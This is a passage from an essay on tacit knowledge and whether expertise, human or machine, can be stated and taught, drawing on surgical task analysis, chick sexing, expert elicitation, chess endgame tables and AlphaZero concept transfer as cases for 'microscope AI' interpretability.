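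Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who became a philosopher, wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". He pointed out that people can recognise one face among a million and usually can't say how. Thornton notes that the slogan leaves it unclear whether they could never say, or just can't say all of it at once. Polanyi also gave a formula for staying upright on a bicycle. A rider who is leaning should steer towards the lean, along a curve whose radius *r* depends on the speed *v* and the angle of imbalance α:

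*r* ∝ *v*²/α

Nobody can ride a bicycle by working out the formula, though Collins has suggested that a robot with faster reactions might. A beginner who memorised the formula would still fall off, even though it is the kind of explicit statement researchers hope to extract from networks.

In *Knowing How* (2001), Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied to Ryle that to know how to ride a bicycle is to know, of some way of riding, that it is a way for you to ride. Part of their case was that English treats "knows how to" much like "knows where to" and "knows when to", which report knowledge of facts. They answered Ryle's regress argument by denying that people must always consult what they know as a separate act, since someone who knows how to open a door just turns the knob.

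The obvious objection is that a spectator can watch a cyclist, know that this is a way to ride, and still be unable to do it. Stanley and Williamson replied that the rider has to grasp the fact in a practical way, and critics answered that this brings back Ryle's distinction under another name. The dispute matters less for transfer than it seems to, because even if the cyclist knows a fact, the only way to express it may be to say "this is how" while riding, in which case nobody could learn it from a journal.

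Collins's *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) sorts tacit knowledge by what prevents people from writing it down. People could state relational tacit knowledge, the weakest kind, but they keep it secret or don't realise that anyone needs it. Somatic tacit knowledge depends on human bodies and brains, as with typists who slow down when they think about the keys. Collective tacit knowledge comes from living in a society. For example, nobody can list the rules for how far to keep from strangers on a pavement, which change with the crowd, but everyone notices when somebody breaks them. Keith Taber, who reviewed the book, explains that Collins locates this knowledge in society itself and sees individuals as parasites on it. Turner (2013), in *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, argues that a fully social account of how people understand one another can explain the same things without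 collective knowledge.

Knowledge about the capacitor lead and the short thread was relational, as was most of the knowledge whose absence delayed the laboratories. Judging the grease may have relied partly on somatic knowledge. Some standard examples of skills nobody can explain, such as chick sexing, have turned out to be partly explainable. The tricks that rival universities kept from each other were hardly tacit. Gourlay, in *'Tacit Knowledge'*, criticizes some empirical research for applying the word to things people knew explicitly, and that criticism applies here.

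Thornton's deeper objection is that, on Collins's account, a cyclist's knowledge becomes less tacit if someone builds a robot that rides by formula, although nothing about the cyclist has changed. Thornton concludes that Collins is classifying tasks rather than what people know about them. Microscope AI needs both a correct account of the task and people who can perform it.

### Could nuclear weapons be uninvented?

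Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi (1995) argued that nuclear weapons could be uninvented because designing them depends on tacit knowledge. If designing and testing stopped for long enough, the experienced designers would die without successors, and a later government would have to invent the weapons again and couldn't simply copy them. The American weapons designers they interviewed stressed judgement built up over years of designing and testing, which equations and computer programs didn't replace. MacKenzie and Spinardi also noted that the Soviet Union and Britain both took longer to build a bomb than the original American project, even though the Soviet Union had detailed information from spies at Los Alamos and Britain had scientists who had worked there.

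The historical evidence is weaker than it looks, because both countries also had to build an industry to produce the nuclear material, which takes years however good the design is. There is also contrary evidence from the 1960s, when the weapons laboratory at Livermore asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources. In about three years they produced a design that the laboratory considered credible. Nobody built it, so the exercise provides little evidence about manufacturing skills, where the laser builders got stuck.

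Reinventing is also easier than inventing. A physicist who used to build helium-neon lasers told Collins that starting one took so much patience that you would never believe it could work unless you already knew it did. Future weapons designers would already know that the weapons can work. MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument supports a delay, perhaps a long one, much better than it supports permanent loss.

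### Weights are strings

A neural network avoids many of the laser builders' troubles. None of its knowledge is a person's manual skill, and secrecy between rivals isn't a problem. An exact copy of a network performs like the original on suitable hardware. One British group built what looked like an exact copy of a working TEA laser, but couldn't get it to work and gave up. Researchers can also test how well a network performs before they study it, which would have spared the sapphire groups years of doubt. They can change one activation and rerun the network in moments, while a single trial in Glasgow took hours.

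But mismatched salience remains, because nobody knows at first which of a model's numbers matter for a given question. The laser builders could also examine and alter every part of their lasers, and one of them still ended up with four theories.

In his 2010 book, Collins defines a string as any physical thing with a pattern on it, and says it has no meaning in itself. *Codes, Signs and the Explicit*, his undated working paper from Cardiff University, makes a similar point about codes. It defines a language as a code that people are using and interpreting. Codes can be converted into one another without loss, which is not true of languages. A model's weights are a string in this sense. Engineers can move them to another file format, or print them out and type them back in, without losing anything, but this doesn't help a person understand them. For that, somebody has to put what the weights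 do into language, and knowledge is lost in the process.

Collins imagines handing an integrated circuit to a computer engineer from before semiconductors. He thinks nothing in the circuit would help the engineer learn how it works, because people can reverse-engineer only what they are already close to being able to build. The network that learned modular addition fits this well, since its analysts already knew about Fourier transforms. But the claim is too strong as a general rule, since biologists worked out how DNA encodes proteins when they were nowhere near being able to build a cell. That took years of experiments, but experiments on a network take much less time and effort.

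Collective knowledge is harder to classify. According to Taber, Collins thinks it lets humans do things that depend on reading the social context, which machines can't do. Language models complicate this view because they learned a great deal about social context from text without living in any society.

In Glasgow, a week at the bench with Checkhov finally worked. He would predict that a change would make things worse, and when the team tried it, it did. The nearest equivalent with a network is to let people practise beside it, attempting a case, seeing its answer and trying again, though this would count as learning from its outputs.

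## Surgeons and chick sexers: what experts leave out, and what can be recovered

Collins showed that the laser builders' articles left out things their readers needed, but he didn't count the omissions. Researchers in surgical education have tried to count what surgeons leave out. They film surgeons teaching a procedure, list the steps and decisions it involves, and check how many the surgeons mentioned.

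The lists come from cognitive task analysis, a family of structured interviews in which experts describe what they do and what they notice and decide while doing it. An interviewer might pause a recording to ask how the surgeon knew it was time to change approach.

### What surgeons left out

Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, filmed three surgeons at the University of Southern California teaching colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a flexible camera through the large bowel. All three were known in their department as outstanding teachers. The researchers asked them to think aloud and be as thorough as possible while the trainees only watched. The researchers then interviewed the same surgeons to produce a checklist of 26 steps and another of decisions, such as how hard to push without causing harm. They scored the steps twice, once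 for mentioning what to do and once for explaining how to do it.

| | Steps mentioned | Steps explained | Decisions described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon A | 61% | 50% | 43% |
| Surgeon B | 46% | 30% | 25% |
| Surgeon C | 50% | 26% | 38% |

On average, the surgeons described about a third of the steps and about a third of the decisions. Some omissions are probably harmless. The checklist includes getting the patient's consent and making sure the equipment works, and a surgeon who doesn't mention those may assume that the trainee already knows. But the checklist leaves out anything that all three surgeons also forgot in their interviews, so the scores could be too high.

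*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) is a later study from the same university on cricothyrotomy, an emergency cut through the front of the neck to open an airway. The researchers filmed three experts teaching the procedure, recruited three outside surgeons for task analysis interviews, and drew up a reference list of 46 items. While teaching, the experts left out 51% of the actions, 71% of the relevant clinical knowledge and 73% of the decisions, though the list had only five decisions. They explained how to perform only 13% of the actions.

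The same experts then described the procedure in an interview. Without prompting, they gave an average of 20 of the 46 items. Structured questions raised this to 31, recovering 11 of the 26 missing items, so the experts were able to state those 11. They may have been unable to state the other 15, or the interviewer may not have asked the right questions.

Richard Clark and colleagues (2012) found much the same with a procedure for inserting a temporary shunt into a damaged leg artery. Nine trauma surgeons who described it without structured questions left out nearly 70% of the necessary decisions. A tenth surgeon, interviewed using task analysis, gave a much fuller account than any of the nine.

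Asking more experts also helps. If each one independently mentions a share *p* of the items, *n* of them together will mention

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each expert recalled 44% of the list, the unprompted score, three experts together would cover 82% of it. At the prompted score of 66%, they would cover 96%. These figures are optimistic, because surgeons with similar training are likely to forget the same things. Sullivan and colleagues cite research from other fields suggesting that two to five experts are enough, but nobody had established the number for surgery. *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools* describes typical panels of more than 15 and allows three to six months for the analysis.

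According to Sullivan and colleagues, a trained analyst needs roughly 30 to 35 hours to capture one hour of an expert's know-how. Feigenbaum complained about this bottleneck in the 1970s.

The extra material seems to help learners. Colby Tofel-Grehl and David Feldon (2013) pooled studies that compared training based on cognitive task analysis with training based on other sources, and found an average effect of 0.87 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average trainee in the first group would do better than about 81% of the second. The number of studies was fairly small, and the effect varied a lot with the method and the setting. Courses based on task analysis might also do better because of more careful design. *A Case Study of Instruction from Experts* examined that possibility in one experiment and attributed much more of the difference to the specific detail in the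 content than to its presentation. These results don't show how much of the gap between trainees and experts the training closes, because the effect size compares trainees only with other trainees.

### Why experts leave things out

The usual explanation is that practice makes a skill automatic. A beginner works through separate steps and can name them. After years of repetition the steps run together and need little attention, and the expert can no longer name some of them. This is close to the Dreyfuses' account of the experienced driver, except that surgical educators think careful questioning can recover many of the steps.

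Experts can also give reasons that are wrong. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977) described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often have no access to what caused a judgment, so they work out a plausible cause, much as an onlooker would. Such an explanation is correct only if the plausible cause happens to be the real one. A language model's explanation also sometimes describes a method the model did not use.

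Dianne Berry and Donald Broadbent (1984) separated performance from explanation more directly. Participants ran a simulated sugar factory by choosing the size of its workforce, and tried to hold output at a target. Unknown to them, the computer used the rule

output = 2 × workforce − previous output

plus a small random amount. The same workforce could therefore produce very different results from one turn to the next. Practice made people better at controlling the factory but no better at answering questions about it. Verbal instruction did the opposite, improving their answers but not their control. Instruction improved control only when people also had to talk through their decisions as they made them.

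Later critics, including David Shanks and Mark St John, doubted that the participants' knowledge was inaccessible to them. Participants might have remembered particular situations and what had worked in them, which the questions didn't cover. The result for instruction is harder to dismiss and matters more for microscope AI. Participants who received correct information about the system understood it well enough to answer questions, but they didn't run the factory any better.

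### One minute of chick sexing

*The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) reports that expert chick sexers often claim to have no idea how they decide, and say they just see that a chick is male or female. Egg producers want to remove the males before spending money on feeding them, but obvious signs such as the comb take a month to appear. In the 1920s, Japanese researchers found that a tiny bump inside the chick's vent, called the bead, differs between the sexes. A professional sexer opens the vent, looks for about half a second and sorts nearly 1,000 chicks an hour.

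Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, set out to find what the experts were looking at. Biederman had puzzled over a published set of pictures for almost twenty years without seeing the difference between males and females. The two psychologists asked Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, to circle the important region in each picture. When they compared the circled regions, they noticed that the male bead bulged outwards, while the female bead was flat or curved inwards. Carlson agreed when they showed him a sketch. He had shown them where to look, but they had worked out most of the rule themselves from the pictures.

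They put the rule on a single sheet, where they explained how to find the bead and described males as round, like a ball or a watermelon, and females as pointed or flat. Novices judged 18 pictures, spent about a minute reading the sheet and judged the same pictures again in a different order. A control group of 16 took the test twice without the sheet. Five professionals, with an average of 24 years in the job, also judged the pictures.

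| | All 18 pictures counted equally | Weighted by how common each type is |
|---|---|---|
| Novices before instruction | 60.5% | 65.3% |
| Novices after instruction | 84% | 89.8% |
| Professionals | 72% | 84.1% |

The share of the gap closed is (84 − 60.5) / (72 − 60.5), or about 2.0, and 1.3 with the weighted scores. Practice doesn't explain the gain, because the control group fell from 59% to 54%.

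A share of 2.0 doesn't mean the novices became twice as good as professionals. The pictures came from a collection of rare and difficult types, and the professionals had never worked from pictures. With a live chick, they can vary the pressure of their fingers and watch how the bead changes. At their best they averaged 99.4% on live chicks, and nobody tested the novices on live chicks. Biederman and Shiffrar thought it highly unlikely that their trainees could match professionals on the job, if only because handling the chick is itself a skill.

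The last few percentage points of accuracy also matter more than they seem to. One hatchery in the 1960s paid sexers one cent for every correct bird and charged them 35 cents for every mistake. A sexer who was right 89.8% of the time would have owed the hatchery $2.67 per hundred chicks, and would have needed just over 97% accuracy to break even. Professionals said they reached 95% in about ten weeks, then spent years learning the rare types. Novices who were given the rule very quickly learned the part of the skill that covers common cases.

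The professionals also seem to use something like the shape of the bead. Before instruction, how hard novices found each picture correlated only weakly with how hard professionals found it (0.21). After instruction, the correlation was 0.82. Part of that rise may come from misleading photographs, which would fool anyone who judged by the bead's shape. For example, all five professionals misclassified one female whose bead looked convex because of the camera angle.

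None of the professionals remembered seeing a simple diagram of the difference during training. They had learned by sorting live birds while an expert checked the results. The skill had looked inexplicable partly because the experts never needed to explain it, and it took outsiders working from their answers to find the rule. Researchers looking inside a network are in a similar position to those outsiders, although they don't always have an expert like Carlson to circle the important region.

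### A formula that beats the judge it copies

It is also possible to copy an expert's judgment without asking how the expert reached it. Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, used ratings that Paul Meehl had collected from 29 clinical psychologists. Each had looked at 861 psychiatric patients' scores on 11 scales of a personality questionnaire, and rated how likely each patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. For every psychologist, Goldberg fitted a formula

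predicted rating = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + … + *b*₁₁*x*₁₁

where each *x* is a patient's score on one scale, and the weights *b* make the predictions match that psychologist's ratings as closely as possible. The fitting used no information about the patients' actual diagnoses. Machine learning researchers would call this distillation, which means fitting a simpler model to reproduce what a more complicated one does.

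The typical psychologist's ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, compared with 0.31 for the typical formula. Of the 29 formulas, 25 were more accurate than the psychologist they were modeled on. The formulas usually did better on new patients too. When Goldberg fitted each formula to only a tenth of the patients and tested it on the rest, it was more accurate than the psychologist 72% of the time.

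A copy can beat the original because people are inconsistent. A tired or distracted psychologist may rate the same profile differently on two days, and these random variations can only reduce accuracy. The formula keeps the psychologist's average way of weighing the scores and gives the same answer every time. What it loses is any real insight that a weighted sum can't express, such as a telling combination of two scores. Goldberg used an equation that separates the two effects:

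judge's accuracy = *G R*ₑ *R*ₛ + *C* √(1 − *R*ₑ²) √(1 − *R*ₛ²)

formula's accuracy = *G R*ₑ

*R*ₑ is how well the best possible weighted sum predicts the diagnoses, *R*ₛ is how well the judge's own formula predicts the judge's ratings, and *G* is how closely those two formulas agree. *C* measures whether the judge's departures from the formula pick up anything true about the diagnoses. For the typical psychologist the values were *G* = 0.68, *R*ₑ = 0.46, *R*ₛ = 0.77 and *C* = 0.08. The accuracy of the judge's formula is 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31. Departing from the formula reduces this to 77% of its value, about 0.24, a loss of 0.07, but also adds about 0.05 through insight that the formula misses. (The total of 0.29 differs slightly from 0.28 because the inputs are averages.)

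Averaging the judgments of all 29 psychologists also cancels random errors, and it worked better, with a correlation of 0.35. A formula fitted to that average scored slightly worse, at 0.33, because little inconsistency remained to remove. The formulas' advantage also depended on the patients. In one of the seven samples, the psychologists clearly beat their formulas, with a correlation of 0.20 against 0.13, and their departures from the formulas contained useful information.

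Esther Kaufmann and Werner Wittmann's 2016 meta-analysis found that such formulas beat the judges on average across many kinds of decision, with no clear difference between experts and novices. But Robyn Dawes had argued in *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* (1979) that even crude weights, such as equal ones, work well as long as each factor counts in the right direction. If so, a formula's success is weak evidence that it has captured how a particular expert weighs the factors. The expert's main contribution may be knowing which factors matter and whether each one raises or lowers the prediction.

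In Goldberg's study, the questionnaire had already supplied the factors as 11 numbers. A formula can't use information from an interview that nobody scored, and it reproduces any mistake the judges make consistently. It is also a poor guide to how psychologists think, since very different ways of reasoning can produce similar ratings.

### Putting numbers on what experts know

When nobody has the data, people sometimes ask an expert for a number, as the MYCIN team did for its certainty factors. Careful interviewers ask for a range as well as a best guess, but experts tend to make their ranges far too narrow. In a reliability assessment for the Australian Department of Defence, experts gave ranges they were 90% sure contained the true value, but the average expert's ranges contained it 36% of the time.

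Roger Cooke, a mathematician who works on risk, developed a method that tests experts before relying on them. Colson and Cooke (2018) explain in *Expert Elicitation* that each expert answers the questions of interest along with about ten calibration questions from the same field, whose answers the analysts know or will soon learn. For example, a panel on invasive species in the Great Lakes estimated the weight of fish landed in 2006 before the official figure came out. For each quantity, the expert gives three values, which they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

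If those probabilities are right, about one answer in ten should fall outside the outer values. Suppose three of ten do. An accurate expert would be that unlucky, or unluckier, 7% of the time. With four outside the figure drops to 1%, and with five to 0.2%. Cooke's full score uses all four intervals that the three values create, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the answers. If *p* stands for these expected shares, *s* for the actual shares and *N* for the number of questions, the analyst calculates

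2*N* Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*)

and finds the probability that an accurate expert would do at least this badly. That probability is the expert's statistical accuracy.

An expert could score well on accuracy by giving uselessly wide ranges, so the method multiplies accuracy by a second score that rewards narrow ones. Accuracy matters more in practice, because it varies between experts by several orders of magnitude, while the second score varies only by a factor of about three. The combined score sets each expert's weight in the final estimate, and experts below a cutoff get no weight. In the Great Lakes panel, two of the nine experts received all the weight.

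Most experts score badly on statistical accuracy. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, collected 49 studies with 516 experts, and only 133 of the experts reached the conventional 5% level. Most panels still had at least one expert who did. Colleagues can't reliably identify that person. Colson and Cooke cite a review of six panels in which experts' ratings of each other followed experience and publications but not performance.

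The differences between experts also seem to be real. Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers within each panel a thousand times to create imaginary experts whose scores differed only by luck. The real panel's average accuracy beat that of 95% of its shuffled versions in 20 of the 49 studies, whereas luck alone would produce that result in two or three.

Researchers disagree more about whether weighting experts by performance gives better estimates. To test this, Cooke and colleagues set the weights using 80% of the calibration questions and scored the combined estimates on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies, but the gain came from narrower ranges, and average statistical accuracy was slightly lower (0.43 against 0.54). The weights can also change sharply with the questions used to set them. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts, eight received some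 weight in at least one split of the questions, and seven of those ranged from no weight to all of it across the splits.

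## Chess endgame tables: perfect answers that nobody could put into words

A chess endgame table is a complete and consistent source of knowledge, unlike the surgeons and psychologists. It gives the best move in every position with a particular set of pieces, and anyone can look up any entry. Since the 1970s, grandmasters and computer scientists have tried to turn these tables into knowledge that people can use, with mixed results.

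An endgame table contains only answers, so anyone who learns from one is learning from outputs. It is still a useful case for microscope AI because people don't have to search for the knowledge, only state it and learn it.

### Working backwards from checkmate

In the late 1970s Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Labs, computed a table for king and queen against king and rook. It covered 1.9 million positions, according to the chess software company ChessBase.

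A program builds such a table in reverse. It lists every legal arrangement of the pieces, once with White to move and once with Black to move, and marks those in which Black is already checkmated. If *d* is the number of moves White still needs, these positions have *d* = 0. For the others:

with White to move, *d* = 1 + the smallest *d* among the positions White can reach

with Black to move, *d* = the largest *d* among the positions Black can reach

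White takes the quickest win and Black the slowest loss. If Black has two legal moves and White can mate immediately after either, both resulting positions have *d* = 1, so Black's position does too. If White can reach that position in one move and has no quicker win, the position before it has *d* = 2. When a move captures a piece, the program looks up the result in a table for fewer pieces. The program stops when another pass finds nothing new. White can't force a win from any of the remaining positions.

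The procedure uses only the rules of chess. The finished table therefore shows how long each win takes and which moves achieve it, but not why those moves work. In 1991 Lewis Stiller published work on endings with six pieces, some of which take more than 200 moves to win. The chess writer Tim Krabbé played through these wins and thought a grandmaster would understand them no better than a beginner.

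### Browne, Roycroft and Nunn

Players had considered queen against rook a fairly easy win since the 18th century. In 1978 the American grandmaster Walter Browne tried to win it against Belle, Thompson's chess machine, which defended with the table. Perfect play would have won the rook or given mate in 31 moves. A player can claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. After 45 moves, Browne saw that he would not win within that limit.

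Browne studied the ending and tried again later that month from a different position. This time he won the rook on move 50, according to Rubery's newspaper column, *MARK RUBERY CHESS*. In *Browne v Belle*, DavidMMIX points out that the last 16 moves relied on repeated zugzwang, where a player must move but every available move makes things worse. No winning position in this ending needs more than 31 moves, so Browne had learned enough to win but still took at least 19 moves more than the table would have.

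John Roycroft, a British endgame specialist, worked on a harder ending, two bishops against a knight. In 1851 Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz had published a position near a corner in which they thought the knight's side could hold out indefinitely. By 1972 Roycroft had shown that White, who had the bishops, could drive Black out of that corner, but it seemed to him that Black could set up the same defence in another. In 1983 his magazine EG reported that Thompson had settled the question by computer. The bishops win from nearly every position, though it can take 66 moves.

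Roycroft then tried to master the ending, and later described the attempt in *Expert against Oracle*. The test was part of a project led by Donald Michie, a British pioneer of machine learning, whose laboratory had Thompson's complete table. *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement* (Michie and Hayes-Michie, 1988) calls Roycroft the world's foremost endgame scholar. It concludes that he couldn't master the whole ending but had achieved "at least partial mastery", which is too vague to calculate how much of the gap he closed.

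The researchers then moved to two bishops against a queen, an ending with about a hundred million positions. They sent 13 grandmasters one of the longest wins from the table and asked them to divide it into phases. Only three replied, and all three asked that their comments be kept private. Michie and Hayes-Michie thought the complexity had intimidated the others. Some may have been busy, but the requests for privacy suggest that even those who answered weren't confident.

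John Nunn, an English grandmaster, got further. He wrote three books based on the tables, and in one of them he divides queen against rook into four stages. White first brings the king into play and pushes the enemy king towards an edge, then breaks three defences in turn, with Black's rook on the fourth, third and second ranks. Nunn thinks a strong player could work out the last stage at the board. Players rarely find the way through the third-rank defence unless they already know it, because White has to move the queen away from a square where it seems to dominate. But knowing how to win two particular positions is enough to deal with that defence. Some of the lines he recommends are slower than the table's, because a systematic win is easier to remember than the fastest one.

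Nunn's stages put into words much of what a player needs, but they don't guarantee success. In 2006 Alexander Morozevich, one of the best players in the world, had a queen against Dmitry Jakovenko's rook and allowed a stalemate after about 40 moves. Nobody seems to have tested players on this ending before and after they read Nunn, so it is hard to tell how much skill they gain from his account.

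### The human window

Michie thought unreadable programs were dangerous as well as hard to learn from. He and Hayes-Michie warned against automating tasks such as air traffic control and nuclear accident warnings unless people could interpret the rules. In an article on expert systems in the journal *Zygon*, Michie excluded any system that "gives good decisions but cannot explain itself" in terms an expert can relate to, which would rule out an endgame table.

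One response was to have a program look for rules in the table. Ross Quinlan's program ID3 builds a decision tree, a series of questions in which each answer determines the next question and the last answer gives a verdict. Researchers described chess positions by features a player would recognise, took the correct verdicts from the table, and had ID3 find a tree that fitted them. The trees could be accurate, but they were so complex that chess experts struggled to understand them (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020, *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*).

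Alen Shapiro and Tim Niblett kept the rules readable by having an expert first divide the problem into smaller questions. ID3 then built a small tree for each question, and a tree at the top combined the answers. Shapiro used this method for king and pawn against king, and for an ending in which a rook faces a pawn one square from promotion. The results made sense to chess players, but largely because a chess player had supplied the main ideas. Researchers on Michie's project later tried to automate the expert's part too, using programs by Stephen Muggleton that invented intermediate concepts.

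Michie explained the difference between readable and unreadable rules with what he called the human window. *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* (2023) describes it as a range set by the brain's limits on storage and computation. An endgame table requires almost no calculation but far more memory than anybody has. A program that starts from the rules of chess and searches ahead needs little memory but calculates far more than a person can. People can use only methods between these extremes, with a small number of rules that are each quick to apply. Nunn's stages fit this description, unlike a large decision tree.

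### Rules that have to improve the student

In 1988 Michie proposed three grades of machine learning. A weak learner gets better at its task as it sees more data. A strong learner also states what it has learned in symbols. An ultra-strong learner must teach a person well enough that they perform better than they could by studying the data alone. Testing for this third grade requires comparing students who get the rules with students who get only the examples, a comparison that GUIDON's developers never published. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends ultra-strong learning as a central objective for AI systems that do science, because a persuasive explanation may not be accurate.

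Muggleton and colleagues published the first demonstration thirty years later, in 2018. They disguised the relation "grandparent" as a fictitious chemistry problem. A program learned four correct rules for it from a few examples. The researchers gave the same examples to 22 cognitive science students, and only one found the rules. The other 21 averaged 1.76 out of 7 on a test, and 5.24 on a second test after seeing the program's rules. Another 21 students, who saw the rules before any test, averaged 4.33.

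The program's rules would score 7, so the first group closed (5.24 − 1.76) / (7 − 1.76), or about two thirds, of the gap. But those students had already practised on one test. Using the second group's 4.33 instead of 5.24 gives about a half, which is probably the fairer estimate. The students could also all read Prolog, the programming language of the rules. In a companion experiment with 78 students, those who could give a disguised relation a sensible name, such as "grandparent", answered more questions about it correctly. Knowledge with no familiar name may therefore be harder to use even when it is stated correctly.

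Ai and Muggleton's team then ran three trials with ordinary noughts and crosses, which showed no consistent benefit, partly because many adults already played it well. They therefore disguised the game as a contest for territory on three islands, which made the winning lines harder to see. Their program learned rules about pairs. A player has a pair when they hold two of the three territories needed for a win and the third is still free. To win in two moves, a player should make a move that creates two pairs and leaves the opponent with none, because the opponent can block only one. To win in three, the player creates one pair, forces a block, and must then be able to apply the two-move rule.

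The main comparison involved 58 people recruited online who had middling scores on a first test. Half saw the correct answers to practice positions, and the other half also got explanations based on the program's rules. On two-move wins, the group with explanations did better (p = 0.028). On one-move wins, this group did no better, presumably because spotting the win is as easy as applying a rule. On three-move wins, it did worse (p = 0.005), although the rule was correct.

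Ai and colleagues attribute the harm to the size of the rule. With the concepts available in this game, their formula gives 2⁵ⁿ possible rules made of *n* clauses. When asked to describe their strategies, online participants rarely managed more than two clauses, or about a thousand possible rules. A group of university students managed up to four, or about a million. The three-move rule has seven clauses, or about 34 billion. People who learn only a fragment of a rule that long may do worse than they would using their own judgment. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers estimated the limits from the same people whose results they were explaining, so it needs to be tested on new participants.

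Teaching a long rule in pieces might help. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) examines how the order of lessons affects learning. In that study, explanations given in sequence helped people rediscover merge sort, a standard way to sort a list.

The most recent trial had a less encouraging result. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, taught people to find a fault in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. The best first test splits the possible faults in half. If it separates them into fractions *p* and 1 − *p*, the expected information is

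−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

With eight possible faults, a test that splits them four and four gives 1 bit of information, and one that splits them one and seven gives 0.54. A program learned to choose the tests that give more information, and language models turned its rules into plain English. Forty people taught themselves, 62 read the language models' explanations, and 42 read short explanations by experts. The explanations made no significant difference on circuits or on two related problems, which involved blocked water pipes and searching a list.

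Among the 56 people who had started well, the experts' explanations improved performance on circuits by about one standard deviation over self-teaching, but the language models' explanations did not. This finding is tentative because the researchers looked at the subgroup only after the main analysis. It is still awkward that the three language models acting as judges, two of which had also written explanations, had rated the machine-written explanations above hand-made templates that had worked in earlier studies. The machine-written explanations were long and well organised, while the experts' were brief and stuck to the main decision. The models that wrote them, DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are long superseded, and newer models may well write better lessons.

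### How many rules have a short statement?

Better teaching can't help if the knowledge has no short statement to teach. A counting argument shows that this is true of nearly all conceivable rules. Take a rule that gives a yes or no answer, such as whether White can win, for each of *n* positions. Each answer can go either way, so there are 2ⁿ possible rules. Now count the statements. There is one with no bits, two with one bit, four with two bits, and so on, so the number with at most *k* bits is

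1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ᵏ = 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1

Each statement can define only one rule, so for *n* positions, the share of rules that have a statement of at most *k* bits is less than 2ᵏ⁺¹⁻ⁿ. For 20 positions there are 1,048,576 rules but only 2,047 statements of up to 10 bits, so at least 99.8% of the rules need a longer statement. For any number of positions, fewer than one rule in 500 has a statement at least 10 bits shorter than the list of answers.

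Most rules would need a statement more than half as long as the list, even if the statement could be wrong about up to 10% of the n positions, because each such statement can stand for at most about 2⁰·⁴⁷ⁿ different rules.

Thompson's table can be stated briefly, because the rules of chess and the backwards procedure fit in a short program that reproduces every entry. A player can't use that program at the board, since running it takes millions of steps. The counting argument covers only the length of a rule, whereas Michie's window also includes the effort of applying it.

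A player doesn't need to reproduce the table, because any winning move will do. Many positions have several, so many different rules would be good enough. For example, king and queen against a lone king has about 37,000 arrangements, but beginners learn to win it from a few sentences.

The argument also treats every rule as equally likely, but in the real world some rules are more likely than others. If the answers were random, knowing some of them would not help predict the rest, so a network that predicts new cases well must have picked up some regularity. Chess has regularities too. The tables for seven pieces cover about 424 trillion positions in 18.4 terabytes, or roughly a third of a bit per position, while random yes or no answers would need a full bit each. But 18.4 terabytes is still far outside the human window, so a real regularity can be too large for anyone to learn.

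A related limit is that an explanation shorter than a network's shortest exact description must disagree with the network somewhere, because otherwise it would be an exact description itself. These disagreements matter for microscope AI only where the network is right. For example, Goldberg's formulas for imitating psychologists' judgments differed from those judgments and were usually more accurate.

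No general procedure can find the shortest statement of a rule, so failing to find a short one doesn't prove that none exists. Ai and colleagues leave open how anyone could show that a model can't be explained. A chess network such as AlphaZero is a more promising source than a table in one respect, because it is far too small to store an answer for every position and has to rely on patterns that many positions share.

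## AlphaZero: concepts taken from a network and shown to four grandmasters

AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched its network for chess ideas that people didn't already have, then tried to teach them to four of the world's strongest players. They published the study as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025). An earlier preprint, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), describes some of the puzzles and results more fully.

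All four players improved. But they learned from positions and AlphaZero's moves, and nobody ever told them what the ideas were.

### What only the machine knows

Schut and colleagues write H for what humans know and M for what the machine knows. Most interpretability research studies the overlap, M∩H, because researchers usually start from human concepts and look for them in the network. Schut and colleagues wanted to find M−H, what only the machine knows. Their example is from a 2016 game of Go, in which the program AlphaGo surprised the commentators with move 37 against Lee Sedol. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, suggest that a general pattern lay behind the move and write that people have yet to understand it.

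In chess, the overlap between human and machine concepts is large. In a 2022 paper, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, Thomas McGrath and colleagues used probes to recover many human concepts from AlphaZero's activations, although it had never seen a human game. Even concepts that look shared may differ in detail, and Hewitt and colleagues expect that careful inspection would reveal such differences.

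Results from a different chess network were more mixed. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) used probes to detect human concepts such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy in the network's early layers but only 50–65% in the deeper ones. They interpret this drop as a drift towards alien representations. Accuracy could also drop because the network no longer needs a concept at that depth, or stores it in a form the probe can't detect.

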